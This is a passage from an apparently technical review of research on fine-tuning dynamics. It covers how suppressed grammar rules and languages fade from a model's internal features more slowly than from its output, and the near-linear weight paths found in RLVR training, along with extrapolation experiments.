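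Deleted rules at first made up about half of the rules in the model's output, but their share fell close to zero within a short period of fine-tuning. When a deleted rule appeared earlier in a text, however, the model still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. Its internal activations were also almost the same as for an equivalent rule that was still in use. These abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more steps.

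Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different kinds of movement in the weights. They trained with Adam, which makes each step about as long as the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and the distance is about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a fixed distance D is therefore

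t ≈ D/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random ones.

With a learning rate one third as high, suppression should take three times as many steps and the fading of internal features nine times as many. Luo and colleagues found this pattern across the three learning rates they tried. They also changed the training loss so that it no longer pushed down words that were already very unlikely. The internal features still faded at the same rate, so continued suppression of the deleted rules wasn't causing the fading. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values slowed or prevented the fading without stopping the suppression.

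They then retrained the fine-tuned model on the full grammar. If retraining began after suppression but before the features had faded, the model regained most levels of the grammar much faster than a new model learned them. After much longer fine-tuning, that advantage largely disappeared. So two models that both avoid the deleted rules can respond very differently to the same retraining, and one couldn't predict the difference from their current output alone. These retraining results come from one seed.

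A transformer trained on English and French showed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it only on English. Well before 100 steps, it had stopped writing French, but the features associated with coherent French began to fade only after about 100 steps. Retraining before that point restored French at once, while retraining after it took much longer. In two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

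Some evidence from ACLArena is consistent with fast suppression. Wang and colleagues took AIME solutions written by the model after its mathematics stage and checked whether later checkpoints still ranked the same next token first at each position. Based on their figures, agreement was 98.6 per cent after the search stage and 98.1 per cent after the e-commerce stage, although AIME accuracy had fallen by three quarters. The solutions average more than 11,000 tokens, so 2 per cent disagreement means more than 200 different choices per solution, mostly at points where the model had been uncertain. Agreement didn't rise again in the instruction stage, so the partial recovery on AIME didn't come from a return to the earlier choices.

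In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the final model for 100 steps to imitate its own earlier checkpoints. Its AIME score rose from 10.2 to 21.3 and its Natural Questions score from 33.5 to 45.2. The earlier checkpoints supplied the skills in this case, so the fast recovery doesn't prove that the final model still had them. Training the base model for the same 100 steps would show how much the final model's earlier training helped.

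The mechanism remains a hypothesis for ACLArena. Luo and colleagues studied only SFT, mostly in small models, and their fine-tuning data were a narrower version of the pretraining data. The ACLArena stages taught new tasks and relied heavily on RL.

### Straight paths within one reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning can change a model in a surprisingly regular way. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives the reward. They saved checkpoints throughout training and fitted a straight line over time to each weight and to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of solutions. R² is the share of a quantity's variation that its line accounts for, so 1 means a perfectly straight path.

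| Training | Median R², weights | Median R², log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, range over 12 settings | 0.73–0.87 | 0.73–0.84 |
| SFT, one setting | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The RLVR settings covered models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three RL algorithms and several datasets. The contrast with SFT is less well controlled, because the SFT run used a different starting model and a learning rate at least 100 times as high as in the RLVR runs that used the same optimizer. R² can also overstate linearity here, because a quantity that wanders at random often follows a straight line fairly well by chance.

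Wang and colleagues think that noise in the reward causes the regularity. The program rewards or penalizes a whole solution, including steps that had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Most of these errors cancel when averaged over many solutions, leaving a push toward patterns common in successful ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of successful responses at the start of the run, though it can deviate more as the weights move away from their starting point. Adding artificial noise to SFT raised its median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports the explanation but is still well below the R² of the RLVR runs.

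Their extrapolation test is stronger evidence than R². From the weights at steps t_0 and t_1, they predicted the weights at a later step t without further training:

W_t = W_(t_0) + β(W_(t_1) − W_(t_0)), where β = (t − t_0)/(t_1 − t_0)

With t_0 = 0 and t_1 = 300, the weights predicted for about step 900, three times the observed distance, had the highest AIME 2024 score. Extrapolating further lowered the score. Alternating short stretches of RL with extrapolation gave an AIME score of 38 per cent after 180 real RL steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100 steps to reach that score.

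Extrapolating the model's logits instead of its weights gave an average of 46.7 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for ordinary RL. The higher score is useful for a developer, but it also means that the extrapolation did not forecast the trained model exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extrapolated model avoids damage that occurs late in real training, when the paths stop being straight.

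All of this concerns the amount of one kind of training. Extrapolation tests whether more of the same training continues in the same direction, which is closer to proportionality than to additivity. In ACLArena, the e-commerce stage raised the Natural Questions score by 6.0 points when applied to the base model, but lowered it by 30.6 points when applied after mathematics and search. Even if both changes had followed perfectly straight paths, the stages would interact just as strongly.

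The proof also gives a reason to expect the direction to change when a new stage begins. The fixed direction depends on which responses the starting model produces and which of them earn a reward. Training in an earlier stage changes the responses, and a new task changes which ones are rewarded. Wang and colleagues assume that the prompts come from the same source throughout. If the source changes, they expect the path to have several straight pieces, but they haven't tested this.

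Regular paths would still make a test of additivity easier to interpret. An experimenter could run the same RL stage from the base model and from a model that has completed an earlier stage, then compare the directions in which the weights moved and the rates at which the log-probabilities changed. If only the rates differ, the earlier stage must have altered how the model responds to the weight change. If the directions differ, it must have altered what the model learned from the new stage.
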